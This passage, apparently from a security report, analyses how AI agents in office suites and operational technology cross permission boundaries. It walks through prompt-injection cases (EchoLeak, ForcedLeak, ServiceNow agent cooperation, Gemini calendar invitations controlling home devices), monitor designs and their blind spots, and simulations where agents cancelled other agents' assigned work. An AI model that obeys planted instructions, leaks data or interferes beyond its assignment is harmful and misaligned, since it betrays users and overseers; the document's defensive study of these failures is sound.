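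Microsoft's main safeguard is that Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) says that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, because of company-wide sites, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft describes this oversharing as one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

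Oversharing comes from excessive grants, but it also increases the amount of information a cross-domain path can carry. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells products for monitoring agents, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious employees, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired". Bargury said Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it, but gave no figures.

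### Boundaries that a suite draws itself

ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets and other internal work, lets customers divide their data, processes and administrative tasks into domains. According to ServiceNow's *Domain separation and Now Assist AI Agent Studio* (2025), these domains form a hierarchy, and users can reach an AI agent's records only if they belong to the records' domain or a higher one.

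Administrators can assign an agent's settings to a particular domain when they create it. When the agent runs, the settings it can use depend on the user it runs as. For workflows that start automatically, the "Run as" field determines that user. If an administrator sets this field to the caller on a support ticket, the workflow gets the caller's view of the domains.

Suppose a company has a parent domain and a lower domain for each of its two subsidiaries, North and South. An agent running as an employee of North can use North's settings but not South's. An agent running as an administrator in the parent domain can use both, so domain separation probably won't stop it from copying text from a North ticket into a South record.

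Customers can enable an agent, its tools or a category of memory in one domain and disable them in another. They can also change what triggers a workflow in each domain. But they can't give the same agent or workflow different details in different domains, so a company that wants different instructions for personnel cases and IT cases would presumably need two agents.

These controls determine who can access which agents and settings. They don't track where text came from after an agent has read it. They also don't separate two tickets in the same ServiceNow domain, even if one describes a medical complaint and the other a broken printer, so other access rules have to do that.

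### Three cases from 2025

In 2025, security companies showed how assistants in three major suites could connect domains that customers had kept separate. In each case, someone with little or no access used prompt injection to influence an assistant working for someone with more access.

| Case | Domains joined | Check that passed | Check that was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mail from outsiders; internal files and chats | The employee could read everything that Copilot retrieved | Whether an outsider's email could direct the use of internal data |
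| ForcedLeak, in Salesforce Agentforce | A public web form; customer records | The employee could query the customer records | Whether text from the form could direct that query |
| Agent cooperation, in ServiceNow Now Assist | A ticket from a low-privileged user; a restricted ticket | The administrator could read and change both tickets | Whether the author of the first ticket could see the second |

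Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, in June 2025. Copilot could retrieve an outsider's email while answering an employee's ordinary question, and the email could then cause private data to leave the company. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Any data in Copilot's context was at risk, including the chat history and retrieved documents.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Microsoft screened for planted instructions, removed external links from answers, and limited which sites the Copilot page could contact. The attack got past all three defenses and sent the data out through a Microsoft service that the page was allowed to contact.

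Microsoft fixed the flaw without requiring customers to act and said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The finders' accounts disagree about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, customers could tag sensitive data or configure Copilot to ignore external email. Ignoring external email would presumably have closed this path, but Copilot would then have been little help with messages from a company's own customers and suppliers.

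ForcedLeak involved Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with sales and service records. Many Salesforce customers have a website form where potential buyers leave their details. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports Noma Security's finding that instructions planted in such a form could take effect when an employee later asked the agent about the person who had submitted it. The agent had the employee's access to other customers' records. In Noma's demonstration, the agent collected email addresses and sent them to an outside server, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

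Salesforce restricted where data could go, but one domain on its trusted list had expired and was for sale. The destination check still passed, although the domain no longer belonged to a trusted party.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain name and, on 8 September, began blocking agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Kolhe (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* that attackers bought the expired name for $5. SecurityWeek says only that an attacker could have registered it, and neither SecurityWeek nor Martin reports a real theft.

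The fix creates extra work for customers. Agentforce Coworker, another Salesforce assistant, removes web addresses from its output by default, so administrators must list each outside source they want to use, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. In August 2025, Salesforce had also started to require human confirmation for standard actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, and its *Security Advisories* warned that agents would ask for confirmation more often. All these measures apply at the end of a path, so text from the public form can still enter the same context as customer records, because sales staff want the agent to use both.

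No outsider was required in the ServiceNow case. Now Assist agents can find each other and share work even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, found that ServiceNow's default settings made this likely because agents published to the same channel automatically joined one team and could discover each other.

In Costello's test, a low-privileged user could file tickets but not read other people's. An administrator had one agent for categorising tickets and another that could read and change records. When the administrator ran the first agent on the user's ticket, it called the second, which copied text from a restricted ticket into the user's ticket. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role or emailed records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

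By default, both agents ran with the administrator's privileges, so the administrator's rights covered each read and write. Domain separation would not have helped if both tickets were in the same domain. A rule that delegation can only narrow authority probably would have helped, because the categorising agent could not change records and so could not have delegated that ability.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni describes only tests and names no victims. It recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and dividing agents into teams by task. This division limits an attacker to one team's tools but leaves the paths within that team open. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents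 for this kind of behaviour.

### New cases in 2026

Researchers kept finding similar paths in 2026. Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract company data through both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches, according to the OECD's April entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). The entry appeared about seven months after the fix for ForcedLeak in Agentforce.

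In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described how one click on a link could expose emails, meeting details and sign-in codes through Copilot's enterprise search. According to The Next Web, ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical.

In December, the team that had found EchoLeak published three more attacks on Copilot that needed no click (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Microsoft had patched the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world use of the attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The attacks sent data out by different routes, at least one of which got past a documented block on outgoing traffic.

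If a patch blocks one way of getting data out but the assistant still reads outsiders' mail and internal files together, an attacker who finds another way to get data out can use the same path. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on widely used products, so the findings don't show that Copilot is less secure than its rivals. The people who reported these findings also sell security products, which gives them an incentive to publicise what they find.

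### The audience problem

A suite can leak data between colleagues even without an attack. It may check that the person asking a question is allowed to see the data, but if it answers in a shared channel, everyone there can read the answer.

Kolhe takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it uses the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent's answer reveals executives' salaries to the whole channel. Using the analyst's permissions instead, as Copilot would, would prevent this leak. But if the officer asked the same question in the channel, the agent could still reveal the salaries to everyone.

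Kolhe presents four vulnerabilities from 2025, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, as examples of the same problem. The comparison is loose, because EchoLeak and ForcedLeak sent data to an attacker's server, and another of the four, in ServiceNow, let an attacker impersonate users. Kolhe gives no documented case of a leak between colleagues, only the Slack scenario. The article also cites a McKinsey figure that 80% of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from agents, but this includes agents gaining unauthorised access to systems.

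Kolhe's remedy is to let the agent use only what every member of the channel may see. If P(u) is the set of documents that user u may read, then in a channel with members u₁ to uₙ the agent may use only:

P(u₁) ∩ … ∩ P(uₙ)

Suppose a channel has three members: Nadia, the finance director; Omar, the project lead; and Lena, a contractor who tests the software.

| Document | Nadia may read it | Omar may read it | Lena may read it | Agent may use it in the channel |
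| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Salary list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test results | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Nadia asks in the channel whether the project can afford another tester until March. With Nadia's permissions, the agent would consult the budget and the salary list, and its answer might reveal to Omar and Lena what the company's own testers earn. With the intersection of the channel members' permissions, it could use only the project plan, so the salaries would stay private but Nadia would get no useful answer.

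The agent also can't discuss the test results with Omar and Lena, the two people who work on them, because Nadia is in the channel. Adding members never enlarges the set of documents. In a channel of thirty people, one newcomer with few permissions could make the agent nearly useless for everyone else. The company might then give people wider permissions just to make the agent work, which would defeat the purpose of the restriction.

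A simple alternative is for the agent to answer Nadia privately, using everything Nadia may read. Nadia then decides what to tell the channel. This adds a step and relies on Nadia's judgement, but it doesn't limit the answer to what Lena may see.

Kolhe would compute the intersection before the agent retrieves anything, so the agent's token can't open the salary list. This is safer than filtering the answer, because text that never enters the context can't leak from it. In the staffing example, this approach would have kept the note about medical leave out of the update, because the contractors in the channel had no access to the personnel folder.

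But the audience has to be known before the agent starts reading. If Nadia asks for the cost in a private chat and then tells the agent to post the answer to the channel, the salary figures are already in its context. The suite would need to check again before posting, using information-flow labels to identify which documents the answer came from. Channels also keep their history, so someone who joins in May might be able to read an answer the agent wrote for April's members.

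Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Okta, where Kolhe works, says its authorization service can answer these questions in milliseconds across billions of relationships. It also warns that outdated permissions and abandoned accounts lead to wrong answers. If a forgotten link gives the whole company access to the salary list, for example, the list will be in every channel's intersection.

### Whether one vendor can fix this

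A single vendor has advantages in fixing these problems. If it runs the mail, the files, the channel and the assistant, it can know who sent an email, who may open a file and who will read an answer. It can also use the same labels throughout, which avoids the problem Wei and Xiong describe, where restrictions are lost between separate systems. And it can repair a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. A company that connects an agent to ten vendors' products has to coordinate all of this itself.

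Microsoft already offers a suite-wide control of this kind. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules restrict how software handles sensitive data, and an administrator can use one to stop Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

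That test took place after Microsoft had repaired the rule. Customers had reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails from their Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the rule. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed this to a code error, and it was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. Other folders appeared unaffected. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested for this before release.

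The direct harm was probably small. In a statement to the technology column CyberGuy, which WFMD carried, Microsoft said that users had written the emails themselves. But the rule was supposed to keep the text out of Copilot's context, and a flaw like EchoLeak could expose anything in that context to outsiders. Customers who relied on the rule went without that protection for at least 20 days.

Even when the rule works, labelling the salary list "Confidential" would stop Copilot from revealing it to Lena but would also stop Nadia from using Copilot to analyse it in private. The rule protects only what somebody has labelled, so an unlabelled budget would remain available. The rule also doesn't stop an outsider's email from influencing the assistant, though it can reduce how much sensitive data could be stolen.

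A vendor also can't decide its customers' rules for them. ServiceNow considers cooperation between agents a feature, so each customer has to work out which of its agents to keep apart. And suites increasingly connect to outside systems. When a Salesforce customer connects Agentforce Coworker to Google Drive, the documents come from a system whose permissions and labels Salesforce doesn't control.

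The vendor is still best able to enforce rules inside its suite, and Microsoft and Salesforce have fixed the flaws that researchers reported. But the repeated discovery of flaws in Copilot and the failure of the DLP rule are good reasons not to rely only on the vendor's controls to protect the most sensitive records. Office365ITPros recommends that customers also use a Microsoft feature that removes whole SharePoint sites from Copilot's view. This feature comes from the same vendor and could also fail, but adding it makes a single code error less likely to expose everything. The drawback is that employees who may read those sites can no longer use Copilot to search them.

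## Paths that reach physical systems

An agent's tools can also control equipment, such as door locks, heaters, valves and robots. Engineers call the computers that run such equipment *operational technology*, or OT. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. The guidance distinguishes security, which protects information and the systems that hold it, from safety, which protects people and property from physical harm.

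An access list limits what an agent can do, but it can't show whether an action is safe at a given moment. For example, a factory agent may be allowed to read maintenance tickets and operate a steam valve. At 9:00, a technician closes a ticket, noting that a pipe is ready for use, and the agent plans to open the valve at 9:30. At 9:20, the technician notices a leak and goes back to the pipe. The agent still sends its command at 9:30, which could release steam while the technician is there.

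| Question | Answer at 9:30 | What could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the command come from the agent? | Yes | The agent's credential |
| May the agent open this valve? | Yes | The valve's access list |
| Is the reason for opening it still true? | No | The technician, or an updated ticket |
| Is it safe to open it now? | No | A sensor or a physical lock on the pipe |

Account permissions settle only the first two questions. And although the agent can close the valve again, that won't undo a burn.

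### Recipes that linked the web to the home

People connected web services to household devices years before AI agents could do it for them. IFTTT ("if this, then that") lets users write rules, formerly called recipes, in which an event in one service triggers an action in another. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) analysed 19,323 unique recipes that users had shared publicly by May 2016. One of them opens a window when the house gets too hot, so anyone who can warm the house can open the window.

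The researchers gave every trigger and action two kinds of label. The secrecy label records who could know about the event:

- Private: only the user.
- Restricted physical: people nearby.
- Restricted online: a limited group, such as Facebook friends.
- Public: anyone.

The integrity label records who could cause the event. It uses the same two restricted groups, plus "trusted" for the user and "untrusted" for anyone. Another label covers sources that are hard to manipulate, such as the weather, and a final one covers crowds of strangers, such as people who vote on forum posts.

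As in Denning's model, the labels form a lattice. A recipe breaks the secrecy rule if it passes information to people who shouldn't have it, and the integrity rule if a less trusted source controls a more trusted action. Some labels depend on the user's settings, such as whether a cloud folder is shared, so the researchers counted definite violations separately.

| Rule broken | Definite or possible | Definite |
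| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity only | 4,432 (22.9%) | 3,605 (18.7%) |
| Secrecy only | 3,220 (16.7%) | 1,927 (10.0%) |
| Both | 1,985 (10.3%) | 1,618 (8.4%) |
| Either or both | 9,637 (49.9%) | 7,150 (37.0%) |

Many of these violations are harmless. The most common integrity violation lets a reputable source, such as a newspaper's website, control a device such as a lamp. Others are more worrying. One recipe turns a smart switch on and off whenever anybody posts an Instagram photo from a chosen area, so a stranger could make the lights flash.

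A follow-up study suggests that the labels greatly overstate the danger. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, collected 732 rules from 28 users and looked at how each person used them. About 57% of the rules had a potential violation, but just over 3% could lead to secrecy harms and 8.6% posed serious integrity risks. The sample was small and came from home-automation forums, whose members may be more careful than most users. The study also found that many rules monitor family members, friends and neighbours who may not know about them, a problem the labels miss.

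Two recipes can connect without exchanging any data. If one recipe turns off a fan, the room may warm up enough to trigger another that opens a window. Because the link is a change in room temperature, neither service has a record of it, and a graph built from software permissions would leave it out. Surbatovich and colleagues simulated users with 30 recipes each and found an average of 1.2 or 1.7 chains per user, depending on the method used to choose the recipes. These figures include ordinary software links and count only possible chains, because the researchers didn't know where people had put their devices or what temperatures they had set.

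### From fixed recipes to agents

A recipe always joins the same trigger to the same action, so an analyst can label it before anyone runs it. An agent connected to the same services can choose its own combinations. The 2017 collection contained 876 kinds of trigger and 470 kinds of action, which makes 411,720 possible pairs. Users had published recipes for fewer than 5% of them. An agent could use any of the others, including pairs nobody would want, and could add steps between the trigger and the action.

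A fixed recipe also allows much narrower permissions. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) replaces broad access tokens with tokens that each work for only one recipe. The platform can't make a device act unless it proves that the recipe's trigger occurred within a reasonable time, which blocks many stale commands. But the proof doesn't show that the condition reported by the trigger still holds. With a one-hour limit, the technician's 9:00 note would still have opened the valve at 9:30.

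Nobody can issue such a token for steps an agent hasn't chosen yet. But a company could write a fixed routine, give it the token, and let the agent decide only when to request the routine.

### The calendar and the window

Google's Gemini assistants could read a user's calendar and also operate lights, heating, windows and other devices through Google Home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a prompt injection in a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate those devices. Depending on the calendar's settings, a stranger who knows a user's email address may be able to add such an invitation, and so control devices that only the household is supposed to control.

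Google had tried to keep the assistant's parts separate. A central model called specialised agents for the calendar, the home and other services. Those agents couldn't call each other, and each kept its own context private. But their output went back to the central model, so text from an invitation could influence which agent the model called next. After the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant could open a window, start the boiler or turn on the lights.

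The user had allowed the assistant both to read the calendar and to control the home. In IFTTT's terms, the assistant had carried out a recipe that opens the window when a stranger sends an invitation.

The study covers 14 scenarios, three of which involve home devices. The others include deleting appointments, streaming video of the user and leaking emails. The researchers describe experiments with all three home devices, but no separate ones for the phishing, disinformation and self-spreading worm scenarios.

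The method for rating each risk is adapted from car security and combines how likely an attack is with its worst financial, operational, safety or privacy impact.

| Action | Safety impact | Privacy impact | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a window | Severe | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Start the boiler | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |
| Turn lights on or off | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |

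Opening the window gets the top rating because somebody could photograph the occupants through it; the risk of burglary alone would have put it one level lower. Nassi and colleagues rated the operational impact as minor because the user can close the window again, but that would not remove a burglar who had already entered.

The researchers report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although their own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. They based these ratings on how easy the attacks looked, not on how often anyone had tried them. The last column is also a judgement, since the researchers didn't test their assumption that beating the proposed defences would take AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of work.

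The researchers reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. Google then required users to confirm more sensitive actions, handled web addresses more strictly and added software to detect planted instructions. The researchers had used the techniques to operate real devices through their own accounts, although Google described them as "theoretical". The assistants ran on early-2025 models, so the results are weak evidence of how easily someone could mislead today's Gemini.

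### A design for network equipment

Microsoft has a stricter design for agents that work on its data-centre networks. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been in production for eight months. The infrastructure is cloud networking, not power stations or waterworks, but one badly configured device can still cause an outage across a region.

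Every tool call has to pass five layers of checks:

| Layer | What it limits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Who may use the platform | Members of a security group |
| Tool | Which services | The network map, but not the device controls |
| Function | Which operations | Reading a device's details, but not changing its settings |
| Parameter | Which values | Nothing in a production environment |
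| Execution context | Under what circumstances | Only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

Each request also carries a *compound identity* made of the user's token, the agent's identity, and details of the task, such as the incident that triggered it. The agent gets only the rights that the user and the agent share, and the task details narrow them further. This helps with stale commands because if a permission applies only during an incident, the agent loses it when the incident ends, even though the user and the agent haven't changed.

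The team that owns each tool writes that tool's access policy, so the design follows the boundaries between permission domains. When Microsoft moved from a central arrangement to this one, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 to 0.8 days.

Agents can't change network devices. If an agent finds a fix, it asks for a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The last part of the path is therefore much like an IFTTT recipe. Some changes to production systems need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

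The system governed more than 20 agents and recorded 1,474 playbook runs. It detected 47 attempts to exceed permissions and blocked them all, and Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average. The agents' workload is unclear because the paper gives both "thousands" of operations a day and 450.

The agents had no permission to change devices, so the absence of unauthorized changes is less impressive than it sounds. A playbook counts as an authorized change even when an agent requests it at the wrong moment, and the paper doesn't report how many authorized changes did harm. The design also has trouble at night, because an agent needs a person with an active session. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the case where one agent's output feeds another, which is how many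 cross-domain paths form.

### One-way data and local control

For industrial equipment, CISA and its partners recommend separating AI from the controls more sharply. They use the Purdue Model, a standard that divides an industrial site into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Conventional predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

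The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. An agent can then learn about the plant but can't act on it. This removes the most direct path to the equipment, but it also prevents the agent from fixing anything.

A bad recommendation from an AI system can still affect a plant if staff act on it. In one of CISA's examples, an AI system wrongly predicts when a generator will need maintenance, and staff replace equipment too early. An invented sensor reading could be more dangerous. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

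Where AI does control equipment, the agencies want a person involved and a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. The fallback depends on people who still have the skills to run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills.

Commands can also go stale when they come from a distant computer. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues review machines that take some of their instructions from cloud services in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*. The total delay includes the time taken to read the sensors, send the data, wait in a queue, compute an answer, send it back and move the machine. A cart travelling at two metres per second covers a metre during a half-second delay, so an instruction may no longer be right by the time the cart carries it out. Outages and mismatched software versions can also have physical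 effects.

Ali and colleagues conclude that the cloud suits long-range planning, while fast safety decisions usually have to be made on or near the machine. A local controller can stop the cart when somebody steps in front of it, whatever the agent has ordered. It needs data only on the state of the machine and its surroundings, not on the path that led to the command.

Local safety controls don't help with every device. Unlocking a door for the wrong person is mechanically safe, so a lock's own sensors wouldn't prevent it. Safety and security rules can also conflict. In a fire, safety rules may require opening a door that security rules would keep shut.

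Newer official advice is more cautious about agents in general. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also warned about software that checks an agent's permissions once, at startup, and keeps relying on the result after circumstances change. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices in October for handling incidents with rogue agents. Such incidents are harder to handle when an agent controls physical equipment, because stopping it partway through a task could leave a valve half open. Whoever stops the agent also needs a way to put the equipment into a safe state.

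### How far agents control machines

Robots can now act on goals stated in ordinary language. Wei and Xiong point to the 2026 successors of Gemini Robotics, a Google system that connects a large AI model to a robot's controls. They say such a robot might, for example, fetch parts or close a valve.

They argue that access control should treat robots as principals whose requests have physical effects. In their model, every tool comes with an *effect contract*, a signed list of everything that a call could cause. If κ(c) is the list for call c, and C is the set of effects that the user has authorized, the software allows the call only if:

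κ(c) ⊆ C

The list of possible effects can be precise for an email because the call includes the recipient. The effects of opening a valve depend on the pressure in the pipe and on who is standing nearby, and the call contains neither. A complete list would have to include scalding someone, so the software would refuse every request to open the valve. A practical check would also need current sensor readings.

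Agents can also operate industrial equipment that they haven't seen before. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a test that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In a run that started from a compromised device at the network's edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. This shows that a plant can't rely on its equipment being too obscure for an agent to understand, but it isn't an example of permitted actions combining, because the run began with a break-in.

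CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency has responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents, including some at critical-infrastructure organisations. The attackers used their own agents, so these cases don't show a company assistant combining its permissions in a harmful way. An intruder in a utility's office network may also be far from being able to control its valves.

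The evidence that permitted actions can combine to move physical devices comes mainly from the Gemini experiments, which affected only the researchers' own homes. There was no documented injury or damage to anyone else's property. If such an accident happened, investigators might well attribute it to operator error, because the equipment's log would show a valid command from an authorized account.

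## What checks on single actions cannot detect

Software that approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss a violation because each action looks valid on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the individual invoice rows into a report file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know what the user asked for and how the agent made the file.

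This is a *compositional authorization failure* in the sense of Pandey and colleagues. The failure can be one run of an agent or a set of runs, as long as the local rules allow every action. The global policy that it violates is what the user authorized for the task as a whole, and it covers five concerns:

- Intent: the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- Purpose: what the agent discloses depends only on information that its purpose entitles it to use.
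- Provenance: the agent's output doesn't draw on untrusted or off-limits sources in ways the policy forbids.
- Consent: disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both one by one and added together.
- Delegation: the agent uses delegated authority only after checking that it still holds.

A harmful cross-domain path is usually a failure of this kind, although a failure can also happen inside a single permission domain.

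### What a monitor needs to observe

A *monitor* is software that watches an agent's actions and can stop them. Pandey and colleagues divide the five concerns into eight kinds of failure and rank monitors by what they can observe. Each step of the ladder adds something to the one before:

| Step | What the monitor can observe | Failure that becomes detectable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P0 | The current action alone | None |
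| P1 | An estimate of what the user wants | Actions outside the task |
| P2 | Labels for sensitivity and purpose | Use of data for a purpose its label forbids |
| P3 | A record of where data came from | Output from a forbidden source |
| P4 | The user's consent for each action | A single disclosure that goes too far |
| P5 | The current state of delegated authority | Use of authority without rechecking it |
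| P5+ | Running totals across the run | Disclosures that go too far only when added together |
| P6 | Data moving between domains | Labelled data reaching the wrong place, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Separate runs, side by side | Disclosures that depend on information the purpose doesn't cover |

The order of the middle steps depends on how Pandey and colleagues chose to divide the failures, so another ranking could be just as reasonable.

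Most cross-domain paths fall between P3 and P6. If a company forbids text from the personnel folder in project channels, a monitor that records where text came from can stop the staffing update. The monitor would also record that the reason for restarting a server came from an employee's ticket.

Separation of duties cannot be checked at any single step of a purchase, because it depends on who performs the other steps. To enforce it, a monitor would have to treat the whole purchase as one "run", even when the steps occur in different sessions and under different employees' names.

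### Remembering earlier steps

Even a very simple monitor can keep track of earlier actions in a run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes one with only two states. It switches from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it blocks all outgoing messages. This would have stopped the staffing update, but it would also stop the assistant from accepting a meeting invitation after reading any file.

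The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built is more selective. It records which files the agent used to make each new file, and this ancestry carries over the way an information-flow label does. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares the file's ancestry with the user's original restriction. To find out which of these ingredients matter, the researchers removed them one at a time:

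| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 harmless cases | Unsafe runs that got through, of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 69 (86.2%) | 5 | 6 |
| Without file ancestry | 48 (60.0%) | 6 | 18 |
| Without the effects of earlier steps | 16 (20.0%) | 3 | 31 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 (37.5%) | 15 | 27 |
| With part of the log missing | 51 (63.8%) | 8 | 8 |

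With no monitor, the same agent carried out 52 unsafe actions in 120 runs. The complete monitor reduced useful work only slightly, with the agent finishing 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. When part of the log was missing, completion fell to 76.7% because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess. The agents ran on small models, and the researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the absolute rates.

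Pandey and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a calendar agent based on Qwen3-30B, an open-weights model. The user had limited how much the agent could share in total. Each disclosure passed its local check, but several together could exceed the limit.

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit, of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22 |
| Checks each action against the user's intent | 20 |
| Tracks cumulative disclosure | 0 |

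The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance. The guard that tracked cumulative disclosure blocked nothing in two sets of 60 harmless runs. Its perfect score is unsurprising because it enforced the same limit that the experiment measured. The more useful finding is that checking intent made no measurable difference. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

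People who approve an agent's actions need the history too. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's restriction and a full log lowered it to 32.5%. Volunteers who saw the same facts with the relevant steps joined into one statement approved 24.2%, but the drop from 32.5% may be due to chance. They also approved fewer of the harmless requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7% for those who saw only the short description.

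### Facts that aren't in the run

A check that sees the complete history of an agent's actions can still miss a violation if the deciding fact isn't in that history. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, called "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount plan that human resources put there temporarily. Only human resources and management may read it, but the file listing doesn't show this restriction, and the assistant shares all three files.

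Wu and Gong tested five models from early 2026 on 60 cases of this kind. There was no attacker, and the tool results never contained the information needed to apply the policy. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the cases. The researchers then built a monitor that had the company's records of who each person was and who could receive each document. It judged 93.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that examined only content. The conditions were favourable because the benchmark included a full and correct record of 30 contacts and 40 documents, and few companies have records that complete and accurate.

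A check on a single action can also lack information about who was supposed to do the work. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes two simulations in which two agents running the same model worked on shared systems. In one, each agent had to get its own software release through a shared pool of machines before a deadline. In the other, each had to resolve its own security incident, and both needed the same escalation slot. The software allowed each agent to change the other's work, for example by cancelling its jobs, but a written assignment listed which work belonged to whom.

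A violation is an action that changes something and that the system permits but the assignment does not cover. There was no attacker, planted instruction or stolen password.

In the release simulation, Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether the software listed interference among the possible actions, and whether it stated what the agent would gain. Each condition had 52 runs per model. These are the numbers of runs in which an agent interfered with the other's work:

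| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interference not listed, in all four variants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, gain not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, gain stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, gain not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, gain stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same permissions in every row, and the tool for interfering was always available. The rows differed in how the software presented the choice. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs across both simulations. Their reasoning mostly mentioned harm or fairness, and much less often the assignment.

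Kanchi designed the simulations so that an agent would benefit from interfering with another, and few companies would reward one agent for another's failure. The rates therefore don't indicate how often agents interfere in ordinary work, but they do show that an agent can go beyond its assignment without anyone attacking it.

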